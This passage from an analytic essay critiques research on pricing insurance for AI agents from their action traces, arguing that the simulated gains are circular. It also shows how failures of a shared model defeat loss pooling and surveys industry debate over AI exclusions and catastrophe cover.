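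The 22% also depends on a shortcut. Xu and colleagues define their measure as the average score of the worst fifth of actions, which here means two actions, but they use only the score of the single worst one. Following the definition lowers the estimated chance of a loss to about 13%. That is below the 15% threshold at which their example would stop the agent for a check, so this small difference in calculation determines whether anyone reviews the database change.

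### Is the pricing result circular?

In a simulated set of 25,000 episodes, pricing by trace reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569 an episode, compared with charging every customer the same. This is a 97% improvement, but the way Xu and colleagues built the simulation largely guarantees it:

1. They draw a hidden probability of failure for each episode.
2. They generate the agent's actions from that probability, with a little random noise. A higher probability produces actions that look more irreversible and have a larger blast radius.
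3. They multiply the same hidden probability by the average loss for that type of task. The result is the "true" cost that each pricing method tries to match.

The trace method therefore uses a slightly noisy version of the value it is meant to estimate, while the flat price uses no such information. The calculation uses no insurance claims. The simulation shows that an insurer should use good information about failure if it has some, but it doesn't show that real traces contain such information.

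Much of the improvement may not require traces. Xu and colleagues report that flat pricing gives customers with financial agents a subsidy of up to $55,000 an episode. This is almost exactly the difference between the average expected cost of a financial task in their scenarios ($75,200) and the average for all tasks ($19,900), so an insurer could remove the subsidy just by asking what the agent does. The amounts are also implausibly large for everyday work, since 100 financial tasks would produce $7.5 million of expected losses.

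Results on real traces are much weaker. Xu and colleagues tested how well their risk signal separated failed runs from successful ones across 5,000 runs of coding agents. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their model scored 0.637, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools scored 0.676.

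The trace value used in the claim formula, R, scored only 0.548 by itself, barely better than guessing. Converting R to a probability can't improve this score, because it leaves the runs in the same order. The model that scored 0.637 must therefore use the trace in some additional way. A failed run means only that the agent didn't complete its coding task, and most such failures would never lead to an insurance claim.

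Irreversibility appeared to be the most important part of the score. Removing it reduced the rank correlation between estimated and true risk from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing any other part changed the correlation by less than 1%. But this test also used simulated episodes, and the formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility, so removing it was likely to have the largest effect.

The idea is still sensible, since a company can correct a draft more easily than it can recover a payment. But it can be hard to judge in advance whether an action can be reversed, as the recovery of PocketOS's data showed.

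Xu and colleagues also asked experts to audit 300 real traces, and the experts accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. This shows that the rules produce labels that seem reasonable to people who have seen the suggestions. The audit can't confirm the dollar amounts, because none of the 300 traces came with an actual claim. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and say their results compare pricing policies and do not provide final rates.

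The results on preventing losses have the same problem. On 1,000 real coding traces, stopping risky actions for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, but the same rules estimated the losses, chose which actions to stop and calculated the savings. A more accurate premium only changes who pays for losses and doesn't prevent them.

### Why pricing needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before traces improve its prices. With high probability, the improvement in squared pricing error over a flat price is at least:

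Δ − K × √((d × log n + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

n is the number of past episodes and d is the number of trace features the insurer uses. Δ measures how much expected claims vary among customers of the same product. If they all have the same expected claim, Δ is zero and traces can't help. K grows with the square of the largest possible claim, and δ is the small chance that the guarantee fails. This δ is different from the one used earlier for timing.

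The expression under the square root is the penalty for learning from limited data. It decreases with n and increases with d, so the number of episodes needed to guarantee an improvement is roughly proportional to d.

A defined role keeps d small by limiting the agent's tools, tasks and number of actions. Suppose an insurer records five features of each action and the invoice assistant takes at most 20 actions per task. Then d is at most 100. A general-purpose agent with 50 relevant features per action and 2,000 actions per task could have a d of 100,000, and the insurer would need about 1,000 times as many episodes to get the same guarantee.

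Large claims require even more episodes. If the largest possible claim rises tenfold while Δ stays the same, the insurer needs about 10,000 times as many. A policy limit reduces the number needed by capping the claim.

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can price defined roles but not general-purpose agents. The theorem doesn't rule out pricing general-purpose agents, because it shows how much data is enough, not how much is necessary. An insurer might manage with less data by summarising a long trace in a few useful features. They reply that such a summary would be hard to audit and would not tell customers which activities the policy covers. That is a good argument about contracts, but it is separate from the theorem.

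The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when criminals adapt, companies change permissions or developers update models.

### Why a shared model defeats pooling

An insurer's losses usually become more predictable as it sells more policies, because its customers rarely all have a bad year at the same time. This may not hold when customers use agents built on the same AI model, because the model could fail for all of them at once.

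Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a common failure that costs every customer $100,000. In other years, 1% of customers each lose $100,000 for unrelated reasons, an average of $1,000 per customer. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $100,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,990

The insurer's average claim varies for two reasons. Some customers are luckier than others within a year, and whole years differ because of the common failure. For N policies, the variance of the average claim is:

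average variance within a year ÷ N + 0.01 × 0.99 × ($100,000 − $1,000)²

Selling more policies shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, because the second doesn't contain N. The standard deviation of the average claim therefore can't fall below the square root of the second term, which is about $9,850.

The table compares this with customers who each have the same 1.99% chance of losing $100,000, but independently of one another.

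| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average claim, independent losses | With the common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,966 | $13,966 |
| 100 | $1,397 | $9,900 |
| 10,000 | $140 | $9,851 |
| 1,000,000 | $14 | $9,850 |

The first row is the same in both columns because each customer faces the same risk. An insurer could not learn which column applies by testing one company's assistant, even if the test were perfect.

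The insurer could also misjudge the risk for years if it relied on claims records, because there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a common failure. It would then see average claims of about $1,000 and might conclude that a $1,990 premium was almost twice the expected loss. With 10,000 policies, a common failure would cost it $1 billion, against $19.9 million in premiums.

The insurer would need about $98,000 of capital per policy to survive that year. If investors want an 8% annual return, that capital costs about $7,800 per policy, which raises the premium to around $9,800 before expenses. That is almost five times the expected loss, although the customer's own risk is the same as in the independent case.

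An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading customers across models or by limiting what it pays for a common failure. With very many policies, the results would be:

| Arrangement | Expected claim per policy | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | $1,990 | $9,850 |
| Customers split equally among four models that fail independently | $1,990 | $4,925 |
| One shared model, with payment for a common failure capped at $10,000 | $1,090 | $895 |

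The cap works best for the insurer. It cuts the expected claim by 45%, but it does not make any agent safer, and it leaves each customer to bear $90,000 in the worst year.

Splitting customers among models helps only if the models fail separately. RAND describes "universal attacks", which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems and could defeat several models at once. These attacks are one of five ways RAND lists in which AI losses can accumulate. Others include dependence on a common model or cloud provider, and a court ruling that suddenly makes a widespread practice unlawful. The modelling firm CyberCube instead groups AI events into six families in *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum).

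Such lists help an insurer work out which of its policies might face claims at the same time. They don't by themselves supply the 1% chance of a common failure used in the example, and the result depends heavily on that figure. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $1,099 and the standard deviation to about $3,130. Nobody has enough experience of such failures to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

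Estimates of the worst case are similarly uncertain. AIUC has put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells insurance against AI losses, so it benefits if companies take the danger seriously. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Companies list remote dangers in IPO filings to inform investors and protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

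Leung and colleagues consider other ways of sharing such losses, including mutual pools owned by their members, catastrophe bonds and government support. A catastrophe bond needs a clear event that triggers payment, and nobody has agreed on one for AI. An outage would be an unreliable trigger because a model could be offline for a day with few insured losses, or stay online and make costly mistakes. A government could cover losses too large for private insurers, but Leung and colleagues think this is unlikely until a major event shows that the problem is real.

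### Impossible to price, or just new?

Insurers may exclude AI losses because they cannot price them, or because the market is too young to have learned how. The Geneva Association gives some support to the first explanation. It finds that generative AI strains several traditional conditions for insurance, especially because the largest possible losses are excessive, average losses are large, and customers know more about their risks than insurers do.

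In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an industry source named Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some customers at all. On this view, an exclusion lets an insurer keep covering a company's familiar risks while avoiding one it doesn't understand. Another source, McMullin, expects market pressure to make some insurers hesitate over broad exclusions.

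Legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that explicit AI cover will start small and grow, as cyber insurance did. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, takes insurers' retreat from AI more seriously but proposes four policies to help a strong market develop.

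GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which sets out AIUC's plan, acknowledges that insurers' exposure to agents is largely unpriced. It argues that agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability. It still says that insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on matters such as incident data, standards and monitoring. Even a $1 billion limit would be 20 times AIUC's current $50 million. AIUC would profit from such a market, but its call for shared incident data is sound because no insurer has enough claims of its own.

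Exclusions for ordinary agent errors probably reflect a young market rather than uninsurable losses. Leung and colleagues found that some insurers sell cover for losses that others exclude, so an exclusion in one policy doesn't prove that a loss is uninsurable. The price of the available cover may still be inaccurate, because an insurer can offer $25 million of cover with a poor estimate of the risk if it sells few policies and can absorb the losses.

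For common failures, however, more experience would improve the insurer's estimate of the 1% but would not reduce the $9,850. Cyber insurers face a similar problem with shared software, and they have still built a large market by limiting cover and holding capital for rare disasters. Insurers could do the same for agents, but the cover would be expensive or would exclude much of the worst loss.

Leung and colleagues suggest a way to test, over the next year or two, whether shared failures are the real obstacle to insuring AI agents. If they are, we should see insurers add special limits or exclusions for failures at AI model providers while still covering mistakes by individual agents. If a major provider's failure causes widespread losses but barely disturbs the insurance market, shared failures are a smaller obstacle than they seemed.
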